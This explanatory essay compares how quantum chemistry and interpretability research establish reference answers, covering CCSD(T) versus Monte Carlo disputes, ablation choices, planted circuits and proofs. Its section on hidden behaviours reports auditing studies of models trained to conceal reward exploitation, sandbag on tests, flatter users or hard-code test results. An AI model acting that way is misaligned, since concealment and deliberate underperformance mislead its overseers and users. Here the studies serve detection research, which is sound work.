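Each of these methods also needs a basis set to build its orbitals from. Chemists use families of basis sets numbered by size, $X = 2, 3, 4$ and so on. A carbon atom has 30 functions at $X=3$ and 55 at $X=4$. The correlation energy approaches its limit slowly, because the wavefunction has a sharp kink wherever two electrons meet, and smooth functions describe a kink poorly. The remaining error falls roughly as the inverse cube of $X$:

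$$E_X = E_\infty + \frac{A}{X^3}$$

Two calculations are enough to eliminate the unknown $A$. Multiplying each energy by its own $X^3$ and subtracting gives, for $X=3$ and $X=4$,

$$E_\infty = \frac{64E_4-27E_3}{37}$$

If the correlation energies are −0.300 hartree at $X=3$ and −0.310 hartree at $X=4$, the extrapolated limit is $(-19.84+8.10)/37=-0.317$ hartree. The $X=4$ energy is 4.6 kcal/mol from this limit (one hartree is 627.5 kcal/mol). Getting within 1 kcal/mol without extrapolating would require $X=7$, with 204 functions for each carbon atom. A CCSD(T) calculation of that size takes roughly 190 times as long as one with $X=4$. Chemists extrapolate only the correlation energy because the Hartree–Fock energy converges much faster.

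The inverse cube is an approximation. Another common formula uses $A/(X+\tfrac12)^4$, and with the same two energies it gives −0.316, a difference of almost 1 kcal/mol. Part of this difference cancels when chemists subtract one energy from another, but for the most accurate work they use $X=5$ and $X=6$. Barman, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling between Thermochemical Contributions of Subvalence Correlation*, describe a recent approach that averages the two formulas, because they tend to approach the limit from opposite sides. They checked the average against a method that builds the distance between electrons into the wavefunction and so handles the kink much better. For molecules of light elements, the average and this method typically differed by 0.035 kcal/mol.

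Calculations on weakly bound pairs of molecules have another source of error. In the pair, each molecule can be described partly with its partner's basis functions, so it has a better basis set than it had alone. This makes the attraction look too strong. The usual correction includes the partner's functions when calculating each molecule alone, but tends to make the attraction too weak. Lambie and colleagues report the midpoint of the corrected and uncorrected energies, with an error bar that reaches both.

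### Reference values with uncertainties

CCSD(T) at the basis-set limit is still off by 0.5 to 0.7 kcal/mol for the atomization energies of nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and by about 3 kcal/mol for ozone. W4, a protocol from Jan Martin's group at the Weizmann Institute, reduces these errors by adding the higher terms one at a time. For each term, Karton and colleagues looked for the smallest basis set that was good enough. They estimate the effect of four-electron moves, for example, as

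$$1.10\left(\left[E_{\mathrm{CCSDT(Q)}}-E_{\mathrm{CCSDT}}\right]_{X=3}+\left[E_{\mathrm{CCSDTQ}}-E_{\mathrm{CCSDT(Q)}}\right]_{X=2}\right)$$

The first bracket contains most of the effect and needs the larger basis set. The second is usually small and changes little with the basis set, so the demanding CCSDTQ calculation can use the smallest basis set. The factor of 1.10 was fitted to larger calculations, not to experiments. W4 also includes five-electron moves, the inner electrons, relativity and a small correction for the motion of the nuclei. W4's atomization energies differed from the best experimental values by less than 0.1 kcal/mol on average, with a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.24 kcal/mol (1 kJ/mol).

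An international group around John Stanton developed a similar protocol, HEAT, at about the same time. HEAT differs mainly in treating inner and outer electrons together, which is more consistent but limited it mostly to light elements. Barman and colleagues write that the two protocols have otherwise largely converged.

The experimental values used to test W4 came from the Active Thermochemical Tables, a project led by Branko Ruscic at Argonne National Laboratory. Compilers of older tables calculated each molecule's energy from another's in sequence, so an early mistake affected everything after it. Ruscic's team solves for all the energies together. Suppose experiments give 10 kcal/mol for turning A into B, 20 for B into C, and 31 for A directly into C. The first two add up to 30, so at least one value must be wrong. If all three are equally reliable, the best compromise is 10.33, 20.33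 and 30.67. If one is much less certain than the others, it is adjusted the most. By 2006 the project had more than 7,000 such determinations for about 700 chemical species, and a measurement that conflicts with many others is easy to spot.

The result is an uncertainty for every molecule. For breaking water into atoms, *ReSpecTh* lists the tables' value as 917.83 ± 0.03 kilojoules per mole, or 219.37 ± 0.01 kcal/mol, at about 95% confidence. *W4Λ* calls the tables by far the most reliable source of experimental or partly experimental reference data. They are partly experimental because the network also includes very accurate calculations. Testing W4 against them could therefore be circular, so Ruscic, a co-author of the W4 paper, kept W4's results out of the network until the comparison was finished.

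### When coupled cluster is out of its depth

Ozone is difficult because no single arrangement of its electrons is a good starting point. Chemists call such a molecule multireference. The same problem appears when a bond stretches, because the arrangement that fills the bonding orbital and the one that fills the corresponding antibonding orbital become nearly equal in energy. Perturbation theory, which is used to derive the (T) term, then becomes unreliable.

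A model with just two arrangements shows why. If they differ in energy by $\Delta$ and interact with strength $V$, mixing them lowers the energy by exactly $(\sqrt{\Delta^2+4V^2}-\Delta)/2$, while the simplest perturbation formula gives $V^2/\Delta$. With $V=1$ the results are:

| Gap $\Delta$ | Exact lowering | Perturbation theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 10.000 |

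The formula works very well when the gap is large but fails when it is small. In a standard test that pulls two nitrogen atoms apart, *Size Extensive Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Perturbative Coupled Cluster Trial Wavefunction* (2026) reports a typical CCSD(T) error of 12.3 thousandths of a hartree, or 7.7 kcal/mol. That is larger than the average error of many functionals that chemists judge against CCSD(T).

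Chemists look for this problem with diagnostics that they can calculate along with the energy. The best known is

$$\mathcal{T}_1=\frac{\lVert t_1\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_1$ lists the weights of all the one-electron moves and $n$ is the number of electrons. A value above 0.02 suggests that Hartree–Fock was a poor start. Another diagnostic is the share of the atomization energy that comes from (T), because if the estimate of three-electron moves is large, the terms after it probably matter too. These thresholds are rules of thumb. They can tell a chemist to distrust a calculation, but they don't give the size of its error, and a molecule can pass them and still be a hard case for some other reason.

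### Errors in the software

Errors can also come from the program. In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 DFT programs for solids. Each calculated how the energy of 71 crystals, each of a different element, changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. All used the PBE functional, so any disagreement had to come from the software or its numerical settings. The more recent programs and settings typically agreed to about a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, or 0.02 kcal/mol, while some older ones agreed noticeably less well. The comparison tested only precision, because all 15 programs could agree perfectly and still share PBE's error.

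A crystal of one pure element tests a program in only one chemical environment. In 2024 Emanuele Bosoni and colleagues extended the comparison to 960 crystals, including oxides, with ten for each element from hydrogen to curium. They used reference values from two programs that treat every electron explicitly to check nine approaches that replace the inner electrons with a simpler stand-in. They also published the automated procedures so developers of other programs can repeat the test.

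*Reproducibility of fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo across diverse community codes* (2025) did the same for diffusion Monte Carlo, the other main reference method, using 11 programs and a water-methane pair. The programs agreed if they started from the same wavefunction and used one of the newer ways of handling the potential that stands in for the inner electrons. Their results scattered when they used an older way.

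Comparing programs will not catch a mistake in the input. Barman and colleagues found that one published value for carbonyl sulfide in a widely used set of W4 reference energies was wrong because someone had swapped two atoms when entering the geometry.

### Two references that disagree

Diffusion Monte Carlo solves the Schrödinger equation by random sampling. It starts from an approximate wavefunction $\Psi_T$ and applies

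$$\Psi=\lim_{\tau\to\infty}e^{-\tau(H-E_T)}\,\Psi_T$$

which makes every part of the wavefunction with a higher energy die away faster than the lowest-energy part. Thousands of "walkers", each one a possible arrangement of all the electrons, move at random, and multiply or disappear so as to follow this equation. The statistical error falls as the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much computing.

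The method has one approximation that more sampling can't remove. A wavefunction is positive for some arrangements of electrons and negative for others, but a population of walkers can't be negative. The program therefore stops walkers from crossing the nodes, where the wavefunction is zero. It usually takes the nodes from a DFT or Hartree–Fock calculation, and if they are wrong, the energy is too high.

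*Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions* describes CCSD(T) as the main benchmark of quantum chemistry and quantum Monte Carlo as that of solid-state materials science. They agree well for small molecules. Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, compared them on larger complexes held together by weak attractions, using about 1.7 million processor-hours. For five of the eight complexes, which had 48 to 112 atoms, the results agreed to within 0.1 kcal/mol once they allowed for the error bars. The other three did not (energies in kcal/mol):

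| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | Diffusion Monte Carlo | Gap beyond error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coronene molecules, side-shifted | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Circumcoronene and a DNA base pair | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Buckyball inside a carbon ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

Coronene is a flat molecule of seven fused rings, and circumcoronene has 19. The disagreement between CCSD(T) and Monte Carlo also affects DFT. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tried two popular dispersion corrections and found that D4 matched CCSD(T) while MBD matched Monte Carlo. A chemist with only one of the references would have confidently chosen the correction that matched it.

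To make such large calculations possible, Al-Hamdani and colleagues had used a version of CCSD(T) that approximates the correlation between distant electrons. Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*, ran CCSD(T) on the coronene pair without this approximation and got −21.1 kcal/mol, so the approximation did not cause the discrepancy. They attributed it to the (T) term. In a large molecule whose electrons shift easily, other electrons screen the repulsion between any two, and (T) leaves out the term that describes this screening. In a metal, where the energy gap vanishes, the (T) energy becomes infinite. Their modified method, CCSD(cT), restores the missing term and gives −19.3 kcal/mol for the coronene pair.

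CCSD(cT) imitates CCSDT, however, and so it also lacks four-electron moves. Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, estimated what those moves contribute. The table combines their coronene results with the other two groups' figures, in kcal/mol:

| Method | Interaction energy |
|---|---|
| CCSD | −13.2 ± 0.1 |
| CCSD(T) | −20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSD(cT) | −19.3 ± 0.5 |
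| CCSDT, estimated | −18.9 ± 0.4 |
| CCSDT(Q), estimated | −19.9 ± 0.3 |
| Diffusion Monte Carlo | −18.1 ± 0.8 |

Treating three-electron moves in full brings coupled cluster closer to Monte Carlo, but adding four-electron moves reverses about half of that shift. The good agreement between CCSD(cT) and Monte Carlo may therefore be partly accidental. Fishman and colleagues conclude that the true value lies between the two references, nearer CCSD(T), and that wrong nodes in the Monte Carlo calculations probably explain the remaining difference. However, they could not run CCSDT(Q) on coronene, so they scaled up the correction from a stack of two hexacene molecules, which have six rings in a row. The molecules they studied passed the usual multireference diagnostics, so those diagnostics did not indicate that CCSD(T) would overestimate the attraction.

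The buckyball's binding energy remains unsettled. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that correcting (T) would weaken the binding by 4.8 kcal/mol, to −36.9 ± 2.3 kcal/mol, which still leaves a gap of 2.1 kcal/mol beyond the error bars. In earlier work, Fishman and colleagues estimated that CCSD(T) was off by at most 4.5%, or about 1.9 kcal/mol. Both estimates are extrapolated from smaller molecules, and nobody has calculated the higher coupled-cluster terms for all 132 atoms.

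For hydrogen bonds, the evidence points clearly to Monte Carlo as the source of the disagreement with coupled cluster. Lambie and colleagues studied two acetic acid molecules. Ordinary diffusion Monte Carlo gave −20.13 ± 0.06 kcal/mol, while their best comparable coupled-cluster estimate was −19.52 ± 0.01. When they let the nodes adjust to the positions of all the electrons, the Monte Carlo result became −19.65 ± 0.14, in agreement with coupled cluster. This calculation took 2.9 million processor-hours, compared with 0.42 million for the ordinary one, and tuning the procedure took another 1.2 million.

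In *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a way to improve the nodes in only about twice the time of the ordinary method, and tested it on 12 pairs of molecules. For hydrogen-bonded pairs, the average difference from CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For pairs bound mainly by dispersion, the difference hardly changed. The binding energy of two benzene molecules went from −2.40 to −2.33 kcal/mol, while CCSD(T) gives −2.70. Better nodes lowered the total energies in every case, so the lack of change in the binding suggests that the nodes are not the main problem for these pairs. This is not conclusive, because the method can adjust the nodes in only a limited way.

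Chemists call CCSD(T) the "gold standard", but it is still an approximation, with smaller errors and a better-known range of use than the functionals that chemists test against it. It is reliable for most small molecules with one dominant arrangement of electrons, but not for ozone or stretched bonds. Since 2021 chemists have also had good reason to doubt its accuracy for large, easily polarised molecules. For hydrogen-bonded pairs, recent work has strengthened the case for using CCSD(T) as the reference. A functional's published error can therefore change just because the reference value has changed.

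## What can serve as the right answer in interpretability

Chemists disagree about whether CCSD(T) or diffusion Monte Carlo gives the better binding energy for two coronene molecules, but they agree on what quantity both methods are estimating. Interpretability researchers often have to decide first what would count as the right answer. They can measure exactly what happens when they change an activation, build networks whose workings they already know, train a model to hide a behaviour, or prove something about a model's accuracy. Each gives a definite answer, but to a narrower question than how the model works.

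### What to put in place of an activation

Exact patching has no approximation error, but researchers have to choose the activation's new value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several common choices. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero ("ablation" means removing a component's contribution). Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

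The choice of ablation method can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose an activation $a$ adds $2a$ to the score of the right answer, and $a$ is 2.5 on the current prompt and 2.4 on average over similar prompts. Zero ablation removes the activation's whole contribution, which lowers the score by 5.0. Mean ablation removes only the part that is particular to this prompt, which lowers the score by 0.2.

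*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a real case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz picked 12 neurons that had large effects under zero ablation. Setting them all to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The effect of the chosen neurons also carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model depends on the nearly constant signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contains information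 about the country being asked about.

Researchers face the same choice when they score a whole circuit. To measure its faithfulness, they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the model's performance remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two were the same. They then rescored the best-known circuit, the one in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Wang's team had reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

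Wang's team had used mean ablation on whole components at particular positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%. Ablating connections was arguably the fairer test, because Wang's team had defined the circuit as a set of connections. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating at particular ones.

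Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives $2.5/2.5$, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\%+200\%)/2$, or 137.5%. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found a substantial difference between the two methods for the real circuit, and on a few prompts its score reached tens of thousands of percent.

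Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever computes it. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Because the two procedures measure different things, getting different scores from them doesn't necessarily mean the researcher made a mistake.

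### Networks built around a known circuit

Researchers can check a circuit-finding method by running it on a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the marking step into an MLP layer that works like a lookup table, and the averaging step into an attention head that attends equally to every position so far.

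Even in such a network, the right circuit depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues studied the compiled version of this program. One of its connections carries each letter's position to the attention head, which uses the positions to determine which letters came earlier. These positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves them unchanged, and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation removes them, so the circuit must include it. An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading three automated methods that ablate by resampling, and none of them recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded the same methods against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. Similarly, which dispersion correction looked right to chemists depended on whether they used coupled cluster or Monte Carlo as the reference.

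A more common complaint about Tracr is that its networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so the networks never mix concepts the way language models do. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. They penalised a network for wrong answers, as in ordinary training, and added two more penalties. For one of these, they took two inputs, replaced the result of one step in the program with its value from the other input, and did the same to the matching component of the network. The network paid a penalty if its output then differed from the program's. The other penalty was for components that have no role in the program:

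$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $M_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on input $b$ when a component $V$ outside the circuit takes its activation from input $s$, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. Training penalizes the network whenever this swap makes its output wrong. Without this penalty, components outside the planned circuit do part of the computation in the trained networks.

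InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues checked 16 of the networks and found that resampling a component outside the circuit hardly affected the answers. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. They also ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on InterpBench, Tracr and ordinarily trained networks. The results for InterpBench were closer than those for Tracr to the results for ordinarily trained networks.

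These networks still have peculiarities that can distort a comparison of methods. ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits about equally well, while plain EAP did badly. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, perhaps because training continued until the networks passed every test perfectly. EAP relies on gradients at a single point, so its poor result may partly come from how the networks were trained. Zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also showed effects from components outside the circuits. This is expected, because the extra penalty lets these components contribute to the output as long as they contribute the same amount for every input.

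The networks are also tiny, and each one runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on a large language model. That is reasonable, but a method could fail on a planted circuit because its gradients are small and still do better on a natural one. Chemists' best reference values are also for small molecules, but those molecules are real and were not designed to suit a test.

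### When several circuits explain one behaviour

A test with a planted circuit also assumes that the planted circuit is the only right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every subnetwork connecting the inputs to the output on its own, and 85 of these circuits calculated XOR perfectly. They tried to explain each circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found that an average of 536 labellings fitted each circuit.

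Starting from an algorithm instead did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for places where each might be running. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms, and in every match the network responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that language models are less ambiguous than these small networks.

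Language models have this problem too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Together they used 2,351 connections and shared only 96. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task. Their result also fits a weaker conclusion. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a search that optimises for the right answer may assemble a circuit that can do the task when everything else is off, whether or not the intact model works that way.

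Yavuz found separate groups of neurons with the same effect without such a search. Yavuz gave three small models questions that needed two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 questions across the three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. For 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preferred answer. This happened mostly when the model was unsure to begin with, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

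One reply is that different circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, in which the model must continue the second copy of a repeated sequence. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only in rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. The tests were capable of finding a difference, since they found one in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

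Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published code to extract circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 small, and about half gave a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements put the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late layers. The circuits' functions also agreed no more than expected by chance, so the statements were not different descriptions of one mechanism.

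The two studies can both be right. The first kept the method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale changed the method, including the replacement value and the score. Miller and colleagues' argument implies that some of those settings define different target circuits, so part of the disagreement does not reflect errors in the methods. This probably does not explain all of it, because the statements still differed 59% of the time when Mahale compared only circuits that used the same score. For circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same finding. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

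Researchers can also reject more explanations by testing them harder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. Two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B$$

A circuit with only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does one with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are the same size. But suppose a researcher sets $A$ to 0 when the input is 1. The full network still outputs 1, because $B$ is intact, while the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the other circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts all of these results.

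Researchers can't try every intervention on a large model, and they can't simply require the smallest circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, and that if a circuit doesn't have to be the smallest, anyone can create another valid one by adding a part that does nothing.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. On this view, the reference should be whatever the explanation is meant to help with.

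### Models with a hidden behaviour

Auditing games apply this idea to finding bad behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

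A game of this kind has a clear right answer, but it gives little information about how often a method would succeed, because a team can't play again once it knows the secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. It had ten models and one investigating team, which the researchers say was too few to estimate a detection rate. SAEs and some probes looked promising, but only after the game, when the people using them knew which models were underperforming. The researchers call this weak evidence that the methods would have worked in the game.

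*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as needed. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. The training data was either example conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, and the training against confessing was either weaker or stronger. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and listed ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct.

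| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

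In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use the model's activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

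A tool can find useful evidence and still score low if the agent doesn't use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model biased against AI regulation, the agent followed the SAE's hints, and its successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The score therefore measures the tool and the agent together. It also gives no information about mechanism, because an agent can reach the right answer from a mislabeled feature.

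The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour made as much difference as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which type is most like a model that has picked up a bad behaviour by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. The underlying Llama model also has its own quirks, so an agent that reports one may be right about the model and still fail the test.

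### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judged explanations by whether they make it easier to prove something about a model. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 models, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

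They then worked out how the models do the task. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. If a proof leaves out part of the model because it hardly matters according to the explanation, that part must be treated as doing as much harm as possible. The proof therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy, and a more complete explanation leaves less of the model to treat this way.

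| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model as three separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that information can take only three routes through such a model. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the larger set of sequences they cover. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof needs only 16 times less computation than the second, and its guarantee is 25 points lower. These figures are the closest thing in interpretability to the chemists' trade-off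 between computing time and accuracy.

The last two rows show the effect of a better argument with about the same amount of computation. Both proofs need a lower bound on a sum $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ without trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. The crude way is to add the minimums of the two parts. Suppose $f=x-10y$ and $g=10y+z$, where each variable is 0 or 1. The sum is $x+z$, which is never below 0. But the minimum of $f$ is −10, when $y=1$, and the minimum of $g$ is 0, when $y=0$, so the crude bound is −10. It is too low because it uses two different values of $y$ at once.

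The better way is to average $g$ over $z$, which gives $10y+\tfrac12$, and move this average into the first part. The first part becomes $x+\tfrac12$, with a minimum of ½, and the second becomes $z-\tfrac12$, with a minimum of −½. These minima add up to exactly 0. The trick works when $g$ depends much more on one variable than on the other, and the researchers knew from their explanation where in the model this was true.

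Assuming the worst also removes the arbitrary choice of a replacement value, but it can greatly overstate the error. Small errors in different parts of a network often offset each other, and a proof cannot rely on this unless someone can explain why it happens. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Nobody could have proved a useful limit on the errors of Becke's functional either, because their cancellation is still unexplained.

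Later researchers have used the method to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering four objects. The researchers converted a new explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and the new one gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. Nobody has managed this for a large language model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that the proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand, are difficult to write.

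Other papers prove more limited statements about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits that provably stay faithful over a whole range of inputs and replacement values. A few changes to the example prompts can lead to a quite different circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that the circuit will stay the same. Such a guarantee makes a result easier to reproduce, but a stable circuit can still be a poor explanation.

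### Choosing a reference by its purpose

Whether a right answer exists depends on how precisely researchers state the question. A component's effect has one exact value once they fix the prompts, the replacement value and the score. For an explanation of how the model works, they also have to specify the interventions whose results it should predict.

Chemists also have to be careful to compare the same quantity. If they compared the measured energy for splitting hydrogen with a calculation that leaves out the vibration of the nuclei, they would find a difference of 6 kcal/mol even if the method made no error. They avoid this because they have agreed on which energy to compare. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on whether to use zero or mean ablation.

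More than one explanation may still pass the test, and sometimes this is harmless. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form, using different underlying quantities but predicting the same experimental results. Two circuits are equally good for a user if they make the same predictions wherever that user needs them. A safety claim also needs predictions about rare inputs. Two circuits that agree on ordinary prompts may disagree on rare ones, so the test has to include them.

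A reference that depends on the purpose is also easy to abuse, because researchers can choose the purpose after seeing the results. The circuit from Wang's team scores 87% by one reasonable procedure and over 100% by another, so someone who wanted to defend or attack it could choose whichever procedure helped their case. Mahale dealt with this by registering the settings, the rule for writing statements and the pass mark before the main experiment. The loosest pass mark required at least 80% of the circuits to lead to the same statement, but the most common statement came from 41%.

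## Benchmark databases and the problem of averaging errors

A reference value lets a chemist check a functional on one molecule. To choose a functional for general use, chemists need to know how accurate it is on many kinds of problem, so they collect reference values in benchmark databases. Pople's G1 set, which Becke used in 1991, was an early one. It grew into the larger sets G2/97, G3/99 and G3/05, but these still consisted mostly of atomization energies, the energies needed to separate molecules into atoms. Chemists more often want the energy of a reaction, the height of its barrier or the attraction between two molecules.

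Several groups therefore built test sets for these other quantities, and in 2010 Lars Goerigk and Stefan Grimme combined 24 of them into a database called GMTKN24. The letters stand for general main-group thermochemistry, kinetics and noncovalent interactions, so the molecules contain no transition metals. Larger databases followed:

| Database | Year | Test sets | Energies | Functionals tested | What it added |
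|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMTKN30 | 2011 | 30 | 841 | 47 | Six more test sets |
| GMTKN55 | 2017 | 55 | 1,505 | 80, in 217 variants | Seven sets of reaction barriers instead of two, larger molecules, more ions, better reference values |
| GSCDB137 | 2025 | 137 | 8,377 | 29 | Transition metals, electric-field properties, vibrational frequencies |

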